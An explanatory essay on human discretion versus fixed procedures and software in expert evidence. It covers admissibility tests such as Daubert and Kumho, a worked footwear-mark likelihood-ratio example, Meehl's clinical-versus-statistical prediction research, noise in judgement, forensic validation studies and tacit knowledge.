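# Human discretion and automated decisions in expert evidence

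## What expert evidence is and where judgement enters it

Expert evidence is the opinion that someone with specialised knowledge gives to a court or tribunal, or a report or output that serves the same purpose. Courts rely on it for questions about DNA, shoe marks, injuries, land values and many other matters that judges and jurors cannot work out for themselves. Tribunals also rely on it, for example when they decide whether a disabled claimant could still do some kind of work. Nearly all expert evidence involves discretion, which is a person's freedom to choose how to examine, interpret or decide a case where no rule determines the answer.

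Laboratories and government agencies have been reducing the room for judgement with standard procedures, statistical formulas and software, and people who know the field disagree about how far to go. Some would trust the procedure over the practitioner. Others put more faith in long experience, or care most that an accountable person gives reasons. Still others would let a named expert use the software and take responsibility for its results.

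### Why experts may give opinions

An ordinary witness tells the court what he or she saw and heard. Under Rule 701 of the US federal rules, set out in *Opinions and Expert Testimony* in the U.S. Code (2011), such a witness may add an opinion only if it rests on the witness's own perception, helps the court, and needs no specialised knowledge. The drafters' notes to *Rule 702* in the U.S. Code (2023) use an example from a Tennessee case. Someone who has seen blood before may testify that a stain looked like blood, but only an expert may testify that bruising around the eyes indicates skull trauma.

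Experts have been exempt from the rule against opinion evidence since 1782, according to *Evaluating the Expert Witness in the Modern Legal Landscape*, a lecture by the Lady Chief Justice of Northern Ireland (Keegan, 2024). Before then, people with special knowledge often sat on the jury itself. London cooks and fishmongers, for example, tried people accused of selling bad food. The 1782 case, *Folkes v Chadd*, concerned an embankment that had allegedly ruined a harbour in Norfolk. The trial judge refused to hear the engineer John Smeaton because Smeaton had only an opinion to offer. Lord Mansfield disagreed, because Smeaton understood harbours and had reasoned from undisputed facts about tides, winds and shifting sands.

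People who need an expert's help are badly placed to check it. As a warning, Keegan cites a 1662 trial at which a Doctor Browne of Norwich gave his opinion that two sick girls were bewitched. The jury convicted the accused, and they were executed.

### Who picks the expert

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, each side usually finds, instructs and pays its own experts. The obvious worry is that these experts will act as "hired guns". Keegan prefers the term "saxophones". The law professor John Langbein reported that American trial lawyers called their experts this because the lawyer plays the tune. In many civil-law countries, such as Germany and France, the judge normally appoints the expert and frames the questions, and the expert reports to the court. The parties can then challenge the report.

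Rival experts who use their discretion differently tend to expose each other's choices, though they also tend to be somewhat partisan. A court-appointed expert has less reason to favour a side, but may make a debatable choice without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

English law lets parties instruct their own experts, but Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules requires those experts to help the court on matters within their expertise. This duty overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays them. Judges had already set out much of this duty in a shipping case, *The Ikarian Reefer*. In Keegan's summary, experts should form their own unbiased opinion, state the facts and assumptions behind it along with any facts that count against it, admit when a question lies outside their field, and tell the parties if they change their minds.

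She also describes an American doctor who attributed a child's severe injuries to an inherited disorder without having met the child. He used only the parts of the mother's account that suited him, and in the witness box he relied on matters he had left out of his reports. The court rejected his evidence because he had set out to prove a hypothesis.

British judges also hold that credentials cannot replace reasoning. In *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1953), Lord President Cooper held that experts must give the judge or jury the means of testing their conclusions. He said that the "bare ipse dixit" ("he himself said it") of a scientist, "however eminent", normally carries little weight because it cannot be tested by cross-examination.

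### The American tests

American judges reached a similar place by a longer road. From 1923 many courts followed *Frye v. United States* and admitted a scientific method if the relevant scientists generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court dropped that as the sole test and told trial judges to act as gatekeepers, satisfying themselves that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a manual for federal judges, puts the change neatly: under *Frye* a judge could count heads in the field, and under *Daubert* the judge has to look at the science. *Daubert* suggested five things to ask about a method:

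- whether anyone can test it, or has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control its use;
- how widely the field accepts it.

Chief Justice Rehnquist complained that this would turn judges into amateur scientists.

Many experts are not scientists, and *Daubert* left open how courts should assess their evidence. The Court addressed this in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Patrick Carmichael* (1999). A tyre on a minivan had blown out, killing a passenger, and the family's case rested on Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had spent ten years at Michelin. Carlson examined the tyre by sight and touch. He believed that underinflation or overloading leaves four physical signs, and that if he found fewer than two, a defect had caused the blowout. He found faint traces of all four and judged each one insignificant. Yet he could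 not tell from the wear whether the tyre had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000.

The trial judge excluded his testimony and the Supreme Court agreed. The justices accepted that an expert may draw conclusions from long experience, and that qualified people can often spot tyre abuse by sight and touch. But they would not require a court to admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert", quoting their 1997 decision in *General Electric v. Joiner*. They wrote that a court might fairly ask whether others in the trade would accept the preparation of even a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff.

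Rule 702 now requires the side calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. According to the official notes in the U.S. Code, a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is enough. The testimony must be reliable but need not be correct, so two experts who contradict each other can both meet the standard. The trial judge uses discretion in assessing the expert's judgement, and appeal courts defer to the judge's view.

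The latest amendment, in 2023, was partly a response to concern about forensic science. Capra (2024), who reported to the committee that drafted it, wrote that a 2016 report by the President's science advisers had convinced him that forensic testimony was in a "sad state". Under the new notes, forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and judges should obtain an error rate where possible. State courts can be strict too. *Maine Supreme Judicial Court Announces Trial Courts Must Rigorously Scrutinize Reliability* (Criminal Legal News) reports a ruling that a Maine trial judge was wrong to admit a podiatrist's comparison of footprints.

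### One shoe mark, from flowerbed to courtroom

These tests ask whether a method is reliable and whether the expert applied it reliably. To see how much room that leaves, suppose that a burglar steps in a flowerbed under a kitchen window and leaves most of a right shoe print in the soil. The burglary is invented. Most of the laboratory steps below come from OSAC's *Footwear and Tire Examination Process Map* (2022), in which a US standards body charted, over some thirty pages of boxes and arrows, what examiners currently do. (It did not endorse all of it.)

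Someone at the scene first has to decide what to collect. According to *Recovering of 3D footwear impressions from sandy substrates*, the options for a three-dimensional mark range from photographs to a cast, and the two supplement each other. The photographs have to come first, because casting usually destroys the print. If a shoe has left blood on a carpet, an examiner also has to choose among many chemical treatments, some of them destructive. OSAC lists knowledge, training, experience and "preference" among the grounds for that choice.

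Police then arrest a man and seize his trainers, and the next choice is what to compare. British forces do this work in two stages under a National Police Chiefs' Council framework (NPCC, 2023). Screening settles only whether a shoe could have made the mark and whether a full comparison is worthwhile, and examiners weigh the evidence later. A mistaken "no" at screening could prevent any comparison. If the work goes ahead, the examiner selects which photographs to enhance, perhaps because they are the clearest or because the police asked for them. The examiner also makes test prints from the seized shoe, in ink, powder, sand or foam, and decides whether they should imitate a standing foot or a moving one.

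After that comes reference data. To identify the make and model, examiners search commercial databases and their own collections, ring manufacturers, visit shoe shops and ask colleagues. To judge how much an agreement is worth, they also need some idea of how common the sole is, and the answer depends on where they count: national sales, shoes from earlier police cases, or the feet of people in that town. (An English appeal of 2010, *R v T*, turned on figures of this kind for a shoe mark.)

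The examiner compares the mark with the shoe on pattern, size, wear, and accidental damage such as cuts, nicks and lodged stones. Some of these comparisons are close to mechanical. If the sole patterns differ, the examiner excludes the shoe. The examiner also excludes it if the mark shows more wear than the shoe, since a sole can't become less worn. But if the shoe is more worn than the mark, the examiner has to judge whether the weeks between burglary and arrest could account for the difference. A positive identification also depends on the examiner's own expectations, because the matching accidental damage must be clear, plentiful and intricate enough that the examiner would be surprised to find the same set of marks on another shoe.

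The last stage is the report. In *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*, a primer on guidance from a network of more than 60 European laboratories, Champod, Biedermann and colleagues describe five ways to report a single shoe comparison. The examiner may write that the mark could have come from the suspect's shoe, that the shoe cannot be excluded, that the two match, or that the mark very likely came from the shoe. The fifth option is to write that the findings strongly support this shoe over an unknown one, because they are about 2,000 times more probable if this shoe made the mark than if an unknown shoe did. A juror could draw quite different conclusions from these statements, and only the last one gives the strength of the evidence.

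### The likelihood ratio

That last wording reports a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the findings are under one proposition than under its rival. If $E$ stands for the findings, $H_1$ for "the suspect's shoe made the mark" and $H_2$ for "some other shoe made it", then

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

Suppose that the soil in the flowerbed has blurred the print a little, so the right shoe would show this much agreement only 90% of the time, and that 2% of other shoes would agree equally well. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. A ratio of 1 would be neutral, and a ratio below 1 would favour a different shoe.

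The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 45 therefore means odds of 45 to 1 that the suspect's shoe made the mark only if the odds were even beforehand. Those earlier odds depend on the rest of the case, which the judge or jury must assess. Suppose that a thousand people could have been in the garden, each with one pair of shoes, and that nothing else points to any of them. About 20 of the 999 others would own shoes that agree with the mark, so the chance that the suspect's shoe made it is only about 4%. If just ten people could have been there, the same ratio gives about 83%. Even certainty about the shoe would not prove guilt, because the suspect might have crossed the garden on another day or lent his trainers to a friend.

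For this reason, Champod and colleagues want experts to state the probability of the findings and leave the propositions to the court. The method still involves a lot of judgement. My illustrative figure of 2% could come from a survey of shoes or, if there is none, from an examiner's experience. The guideline allows either, as long as the examiner discloses which one was used.

The choice of propositions matters as much. In the primer's example, a burglary with a hammer, the DNA in blood on the window frame is more than a billion times more probable if the suspect left the stain than if an unrelated stranger did. The ratio for the DNA on the hammer's handle is only about 400, because the question is how the DNA got there, and someone else could have carried it.

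### Four degrees of automation

Machines can take over a few of these choices or nearly all of them. A machine that takes over only a few serves as a measuring tool. For example, an instrument shows that a powder is 27% cocaine, plus or minus two percentage points, and a person works out what that means for the case.

Software can also advise an expert by producing output that already bears on the conclusion. Programs that help examiners find a shoe's make and model have existed for some time, and NIST, the US standards institute, has been building tools to help them compare size, wear and accidental damage. Jang, Carriquiry and Park (2025), in *Enhancing forensic shoeprint analysis*, tested a deep-learning program that gives a pair of shoeprint images a similarity score between zero and one. An examiner can weigh such a score against the other evidence and disagree with it.

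American law has an odd gap when a party offers software output without an expert. If software underlies a human expert's opinion, a judge may examine the software under *Daubert* (National Academies, *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence*, 2025). If prosecutors offer the output by itself, they need only show that it is relevant and authentic, according to *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024). Courts have admitted Google Earth results on that basis. A proposed federal Rule 707 is meant to close the gap.

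Sometimes a rule replaces the expert entirely. In US disability claims, for example, an official table lists combinations of age, education, work history and remaining physical capacity. If a claimant matches one of its rows, the table gives the result, "disabled" or "not disabled", and no vocational expert is needed. The table is a fixed procedure, meaning a formula, table or program that always gives the same output for the same recorded inputs. An automated decision is an outcome that comes from a fixed procedure or a machine-learning system without a person judging the individual case.

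The degrees measure how much is left for a person to decide, which has little to do with how advanced the technology is. A table on paper can replace an expert entirely, and a neural network may only give the expert advice. Some scales are finer, and CSAFE's *Algorithms in Forensic Science* describes one with six levels, from no algorithmic influence to complete influence.

Institutions have practical reasons to move along the scale towards automation. Cases queue up, specialists are expensive, and a program can process the next file at little extra cost. Experts also disagree, and some of that disagreement is noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. A fixed procedure removes that variation wherever the inputs agree, although *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* warns that the uniformity may deprive courts of a way to correct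 unjust results. Scholars have also pressed for algorithms to support subjective conclusions with data, but Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, observed that practitioners have been reluctant to use them. In *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, Swofford and Champod (2022) consulted people across the American justice system and described a split between those who see greater rigour in these tools and those who object that they are opaque.

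## The case for fixed procedures over expert discretion

The case for fixed procedures starts with an experiment that psychologists have repeated well over a hundred times. Researchers use the same facts about a group of people to get predictions from an expert and from a formula, and later check which predictions were right more often. The formula is usually at least as accurate as the expert. If that holds for the questions courts ask, a court that lets an expert depart from a tested formula accepts extra mistakes. It also lets the result depend on which expert took the case.

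### Meehl's comparison

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, made the argument famous in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared specialists' informal judgment, which he called clinical prediction, with statistical prediction, which uses a table or formula built from what happened to similar people in the past. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl's question was narrow. There had to be a short list of possible outcomes (a prisoner reoffends or doesn't), and the specialist and the formula had to work from the same data. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

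In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess picked 21 facts about men seeking parole in Illinois, such as their age, their offence and whether they had held a job. He gave each man one point for every fact in his favour and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Burgess also compared his scores with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the score. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the score. The better psychiatrist on each question did about as well as simple addition, but the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the score produced a prediction for every man.

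*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that by 1954 about 20 comparisons had been made between formulas and clinicians' judgment, and that the formula did at least as well in every one. Recht summarises two larger reviews that followed. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 comparisons. The formula was clearly better in 46%, the two were about level in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in fewer than 6%. On average, the formula was about 10% more accurate. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) searched 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and found 67 studies. In the 48 most rigorous comparisons, 52% favoured the formula, 38% were about level and 10% favoured the clinician, with an average gain in accuracy of 13% for the formula.

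The experts often did as well as the formulas, but even then a formula is cheaper and quicker than an expert.

The part of this research that matters most to criminal courts is predicting reoffending, and for years it was weak. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (2021), Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews. The reviews favoured structured tools, but none had directly compared the tools with unstructured judgement. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used a legal or administrative decision as a stand-in for a clinician's opinion.

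The team then ran its own meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), using a method registered in advance. It included only studies that had directly compared a tool with unstructured judgement, and the 31 it found covered 45,673 judgements. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, and this was still true after the researchers allowed for flawed studies.

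Outperforming an unaided clinician is a fairly low standard, though. Ryland, Burghart and colleagues reviewed the tools that police officers use in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*. Burghart reports in *Risk assessment at the policing stage* that the review covered 29 studies and about 256,000 people, and that the tools' pooled score was 0.67. This score is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Studies led by a tool's own developers reported notably better results than independent ones.

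High-risk labels are often wrong, too. Palo Alto University reports that only 41% of the people whom violence risk tools rated high-risk later committed a violent offence, while 91% of low-risk ratings were correct. Accuracy did not differ significantly between ratings produced by a formula and ratings made by clinicians who had worked through a set list of factors. This weakens the case for removing the expert altogether, because much of the gain may come from making every assessor consider the same factors.

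### Why a formula can beat the expert who inspired it

A formula that outperforms an expert may contain nothing the expert didn't already know. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a researcher's online notebook, illustrates this with heart disease. Doctors list the features of an electrocardiogram they look at when deciding whether a patient needs treatment within a year, and a statistical model fitted to those features determines only how much weight each one gets.

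In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a formula for each of 29 clinicians that imitated that clinician's diagnoses, without using any information about which diagnoses were correct. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Dawes (1979) presented evidence in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that a formula can beat clinical intuition even when it gives every fact equal weight, as Burgess's had.

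The formula's advantage is that it weighs the same facts in the same way every time. To see what that is worth, suppose that 100 prisoners have identical files and that 30 of them will reoffend. A common way to mark a forecast is the Brier score: take the probability $p$ that the forecaster gave, subtract it from what happened (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), and square the result. Low scores are good. If a forecaster gives all 100 men the same probability, the average score is

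$$0.3(1-p)^2 + 0.7p^2$$

The average score is lowest when $p$ is 0.3, where it equals 0.21. A psychiatrist might also average 30% across these men, but say 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half for reasons unrelated to who reoffends, such as being tired or having just read a shocking file. Her average score would be 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the difference between each of her forecasts and 0.3.

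Recht proves that if everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success, the best prediction for people with the same recorded data depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. It is therefore unsurprising that statistics outperforms expert judgment. He calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of metric settles which method is best, and he describes the contest as a rigged game.

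The psychiatrist could still beat the formula if her estimates varied with the men's actual risk. Suppose she had noticed something missing from the files, and the men she rated at 10% really do reoffend at that rate, as do the men she rated at 50%. Her score would then fall to 0.17, better than the formula's 0.21. Whether experts outperform the formula therefore depends largely on whether their departures from it reflect real differences in risk.

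Meehl accepted that experts might sometimes be right to override a formula, as when they know that a regular cinema-goer has just broken a leg. But he proposed counting how often clinicians were right when they called a case an exception, and ignoring these hunches if the formula did better. In 1966 another psychologist, Jack Sawyer, extended the comparison to clinicians who had extra information, such as an interview, that the formula lacked. He still found no evidence in the clinicians' favour.

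### Noise as an injustice

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that noise in how the law treats people is unfair in itself, apart from any loss of accuracy. They cite a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges read the same 16 invented cases. The average prison term was about seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by nearly four. An offender has no more reason to accept a longer sentence because of which judge was assigned than because of a lottery. A sentence that is too long and another that is too short don't cancel out, because both are unjust.

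This variation is easy to miss, because a claimant or defendant normally sees only one decision. In one published example, an insurance company's executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. When the underwriters priced identical cases, the typical difference was 55%.

The book's central formula is

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

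Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, which measures how widely they scatter around their own average. Suppose the right compensation for an injury is £50,000, and one expert values it at £40,000 and another at £70,000. Their average is £55,000, so the bias is £5,000. Each valuation is £15,000 from that average, so the noise is £15,000. In thousands of pounds, the mean squared error is 5² + 15² = 250. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same answer, because one expert is 10 too low and the other 20 too high, and the average of 100 and 400 is 250.

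If a table that awards £55,000 every time replaced both experts, the bias would stay the same, but the noise would disappear and the mean squared error would drop from 250 to 25. People with the same injury would also receive the same amount.

But a table that awarded £34,000 every time would be just as consistent, and its mean squared error would be 256, slightly worse than that of the two experts who disagreed. Its error would also be harder to detect, because no second opinion would disagree with it. In practice, nobody knows the right figure for an injury. An agency can still measure noise by sending the same file to several people, but it can't measure bias that way. If it judges its reforms by consistency alone, it could therefore record an improvement when its decisions have become worse.

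Kahneman and his co-authors don't want rules everywhere, and one of their milder remedies is to combine several independent judgements. Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, cite an example from fingerprint research. Individual experts missed 15% of true matches and declared false matches in 2.8% of comparisons of prints from different people. When the researchers took the most common answer from groups of three experts, those rates fell to 4% and zero. Novices gained almost nothing, because their misses fell from 24% to 21% but their false matches rose from 60% to 71%. Combining answers removes noise, but it also strengthens any mistake that most people in the group tend to make.

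### Forensic methods that rest on experience

Those fingerprint figures exist because researchers had begun to ask forensic examiners for the kind of evidence Meehl asked of clinicians. In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the US National Research Council concluded that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link a trace to one person or object consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Examiners of fingerprints, bullets and bite marks had decades of casework behind them, but casework is a poor way to learn, because the true source of a mark is usually unknown and an examiner who makes a false match may never find out.

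The 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which impressed Capra, went further. It concluded that experience, certificates and good professional practice cannot substitute for evidence that a method is accurate. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, it called for "black-box" studies. In these studies, many examiners analyse samples whose source is known to the researchers, who count the errors without asking how the examiners reached their answers.

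By this standard, PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison but warned that false matches were probably more common than many jurors would expect. Firearms comparison fell short, with only one suitable study, and bite-mark comparison fell far short. The council found no suitable studies of whether examiners can match a shoe mark to a particular shoe by its cuts and nicks, which is what the examiner in the flowerbed case would be trying to do. It also urged laboratories to turn subjective methods into objective ones, with steps defined clearly enough for a program, or a person using little judgement, to carry out.

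Researchers have done more testing since PCAST's report. The FBI fingerprint study on which PCAST relied had reported false matches in 0.1% of the relevant comparisons and misses in 7.5%. In a later FBI-backed study of 173 firearms examiners, Monson and colleagues (2023) reported false-match rates below 1% for both bullets and cartridge cases. Footwear examiners have also taken part in a black-box study. On these results, experienced people are good at some tasks, which counts in the practitioners' favour, though courts had relied on them for decades before anyone had properly checked.

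Even a simple error rate depends on how one counts undecided answers. Bali and colleagues give the example of a listener who hears six pairs of recordings, where both recordings in each pair are of the same speaker. The listener gets three pairs right, gets one wrong and can't decide on two. The miss rate is 25% if the undecided answers are excluded and 50% if they count as errors. Forensic scientists disagree about which is correct. Bali and colleagues would avoid the problem by asking for likelihood ratios and scoring those.

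### Listeners against a voice-comparison program

They scored voice comparison in this way. Judges and jurors in many countries compare voices themselves, by ear. In the English case of *R v Flynn* (2008), specialists said the recordings were too poor for them to compare. The Court of Appeal nevertheless suggested that a jury could make the comparison if the judge gave suitable directions.

Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, the first paper in the same series, tested how well people do this. They copied the conditions of a real case, in which one recording was a telephone call with background voices and the other was an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. Each recording lasted about 15 seconds. The 169 listeners, all of whom had university degrees because judges do, heard 61 pairs of recordings. For each pair, the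 listeners and a program based on a deep neural network gave likelihood ratios for the same speaker versus different speakers.

The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty for a likelihood ratio $LR$ is $\log_2(1 + 1/LR)$ when the pair has one speaker and $\log_2(1 + LR)$ when it has two. A neutral answer of 1 always receives a penalty of 1. An answer of 100 to 1 receives a penalty of about 0.01 if it favors the correct side and about 6.7 if it favors the wrong one.

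The program's average score was 0.42, where lower is better. The best listener scored 0.51. Of the 169 listeners, 104 scored 1 or more, which is no better than answering "neutral" every time. Three-quarters of the Spanish speakers, who knew the language less well, scored 1 or more. When answers were counted only as right or wrong, the program was correct on 87% of the pairs, and no listener matched it.

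Basu and colleagues then let 57 new listeners see the program's ratio for each pair before they answered. They did much better than people who only listened, but none of them beat the program's score. The best listener, who scored 0.43, stayed close to the program's ratios. The researchers concluded that judges should rely only on expert testimony based on a validated system, and not on their own listening.

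The study provides strong evidence against amateur listening, but it did not test trained experts. The paper cites two earlier studies in which practitioners equalled or beat automatic systems, though the technology has improved since. Geoffrey Morrison, one of the paper's authors, also directs a forensic consultancy.

Juries may do better than judges sitting alone. In their later paper, Bali and colleagues asked 23 groups of five to twelve people to discuss 12 of the pairs and agree on an answer. Five groups beat the program. The comparison was somewhat biased against the program, because the 12 pairs included too many on which it had already done badly, and its score worsened from 0.42 to 0.60. Still, the groups did clearly better than individuals, and better than the average of their own members' separate answers.

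### What average accuracy leaves out

All these comparisons measure accuracy across many cases. Suppose a formula is right 95% of the time in ordinary cases but always wrong in an unusual kind of case that turns up once in 200. Those failures lower its overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and a test with 61 items might not include any such cases. Every speaker in the voice study was an adult man with an Australian accent, so its results are weak evidence of how the program would handle a child's voice. Meehl's answer is to count how often the expert is right about exceptions, but this only works if there are enough exceptions to count.

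An average can also hide which mistakes a method makes. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that differences between doctors and diagnostic rules probably came from using different thresholds for calling a patient ill. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed illness does compared with a false alarm. Courts face a similar choice, since most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Someone has to build that preference into a formula, because it can't be derived from more data.

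Formulas also go out of date as the population changes. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades after they stop working well.

The outcome used to test a risk assessment tool may be a poor guide to what the court wants to know. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of people leaving secure hospitals. Nearly all measured violence by new offences or recidivism, and only three used reports from the patients or people who knew them, so a tool tested this way may partly be predicting who gets caught.

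Predictions of reoffending can at least be checked against new convictions. When a tribunal decides whether someone is too disabled to work, or a court sets compensation for a lost hand, no later event shows who was right. Researchers can test whether a formula is cheaper and more consistent than the experts it replaces, and whether it reproduces their average decision, but they can't use Meehl's method to show that it is more accurate. Recht notes that far more kinds of data are machine-readable now than in Meehl's day, when computers could barely recognise printed characters, and that language models can process whole medical records. Such programs can attempt far more of the questions that tribunals ask, but many of those questions still have no outcome against which to score the answers.

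## The case for local context and practitioner experience

People who trust experienced practitioners point out that a formula can do well on average and still fail in unusual cases. A fixed procedure uses only the facts entered into it. Every extra box on a form takes time to fill in and check, so an agency that wants quick decisions keeps only the boxes that matter most often. A practitioner who handles the shoe or meets the claimant will sometimes notice a fact the form leaves out, and if that fact should change the answer, the procedure gives the wrong one.

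Nobody will find the mistake by checking the records. In the flowerbed burglary, 2% of other shoes would have agreed with the mark as well as the suspect's did, which gave a likelihood ratio of 45. Suppose a local outlet shop had just sold off that model cheaply, so that 20% of the shoes in town would agree. The ratio would fall to 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5. An examiner who lives nearby might know about the sale. An auditor comparing this file with one from another town would see the same pattern, size and wear in both, and would probably approve of both receiving the same answer. The disability table likewise cannot account for anything about a claimant that it has no column for.

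The sale is part of the case context, meaning facts about a case beyond the item or score under assessment. Context is task-relevant if it bears logically on the expert's question and task-irrelevant if it doesn't. The sale is task-relevant because it bears on how common the shoe is. A suspect's confession is task-irrelevant, though an examiner who hears of it may find the shoe evidence more convincing. The argument for local knowledge depends on practitioners being able to use task-relevant facts without being swayed by task-irrelevant ones, and only experiments can establish whether they can.

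### Broken legs

Meehl's broken-leg case is still the best-known example of what a practitioner can add. A formula uses a professor's age, academic field and personality score to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but then his family doctor mentions that he has broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are rare, and whoever built it from data on a few hundred people may not have come across one.

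Collecting more data helps only up to a point. The professor might instead have a burst pipe, a sick child or a funeral to attend. Each such event is rare, but there are too many for any designer to think of them all.

The example is persuasive partly because a broken leg is easy to recognise and leaves little doubt about the outcome. Most of what practitioners notice is less clear, such as an odd scuff on a sole or an evasive manner in an interview. Suppose a formula handles 1,000 cases. It is wrong in the ten that involve a "broken leg" and right in 90% of the other 990. A practitioner who spots all ten exceptions gains ten correct answers. But each time she mistakes an ordinary case for an exception and reverses the prediction, she has a 10% chance of correcting an error and a 90% chance of creating one, an average loss of 0.8 correct answers. After thirteen such mistakes, she loses an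 average of 10.4 correct answers, more than she gained. She therefore has to keep the formula's prediction in almost 99% of the ordinary cases just to match its accuracy.

In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed the research and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula do so too often.

The calculation changes if some mistakes are worse than others. If missing a genuine exception did ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, perhaps because it sent an innocent person to prison, the same practitioner could raise about 125 false alarms before her discretion did more harm than good. The value of her discretion therefore depends on how common real exceptions are, how well she recognises them and how much harm missing one does. Experience can improve only her ability to recognise them, and doesn't always do so.

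### Knowledge that practitioners can't write down

The doctor in Meehl's example can say what is wrong with the professor, and anyone can check. The problem is harder when practitioners can't fully explain what they have noticed. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge, which is skill that someone gains by practice and can't completely put into rules.

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi pointed out that the police had partly solved this by giving witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. A witness could then pass on much of what he knew, but still couldn't explain how he matched the pictures to his memory.

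In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student can see the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, but nothing that the experts are talking about. After some weeks of studying X-rays while listening to the experts, he starts to see the lungs, and then the signs of disease. A rulebook could not have replaced those weeks, because he would not have understood its terms until he had learned to see what they referred to.

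In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that people acquire specialist tacit knowledge by spending time among those who already have it. Collins had earlier studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded from the published articles alone. They needed contact with someone who had already built one.

Collins and Evans also distinguished the ability to do a specialist's work from the ability to talk about it competently, which they called interactional expertise. Collins, who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, answered technical questions in writing, and most of the physicists who read his answers couldn't tell them from a colleague's. This suggests that an outsider who has studied a field closely can question its practitioners in court without being able to do their job, so tacit knowledge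 is a weak reason for refusing outside scrutiny.

Tacit knowledge is not necessarily accurate. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist known for admiring firefighters' intuitions, agreed that experts deserve trust only if their work contains regular patterns and they get good feedback on those patterns. Footwear examiners see plenty of regular patterns but get little feedback from casework. An examiner may become very good at seeing faint detail, because a colleague or a test print can correct her, but remain poor at judging how many other shoes would share it.

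### Inside the crime laboratory

Beth Bechky, who studies how people in different occupations work together, watched forensic scientists in an American crime laboratory for eighteen months and described them in *Blood, Powder, and Residue* (2021). The analysts learned much of their craft at the bench, alongside senior colleagues, and had other analysts check their conclusions. They also worked in what Bechky called a "culture of anticipation". Few cases ended in testimony, but any might, so analysts wrote their notes and chose their words with cross-examination in mind.

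Much of practitioners' judgement passes through colleagues before it reaches a court, so it doesn't rest on one person's instinct alone. That is a point in their favour, but agreement can't reveal a mistake that the colleagues share. Bechky also found that the success of DNA profiling had changed how people judged other kinds of forensic work, an effect she called "DNA envy".

Fingerprint examiners have felt that pressure for decades. As with shoe soles, the value of a match depends on how rare the matching details are. *First impressions matter* (Cole and Sola, 2025) reports that for nearly a century, examiners assumed that beyond some amount of agreement, only one finger in the world could have left the print. No research had established that amount. Some examiners used an arbitrary number of matching features, and others judged for themselves when there was enough agreement.

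A statistical tool could estimate the rarity instead. Cole and Sola carried out 19 interviews with 21 people from laboratories, universities, government agencies and companies to find out why examiners still had no such tool in general use. They set aside the usual explanation, that examiners resist statistics, and chose people broadly sympathetic to using them. They concluded that examiners lacked a "forensic device", meaning a sound statistical model inside software that an ordinary examiner could use.

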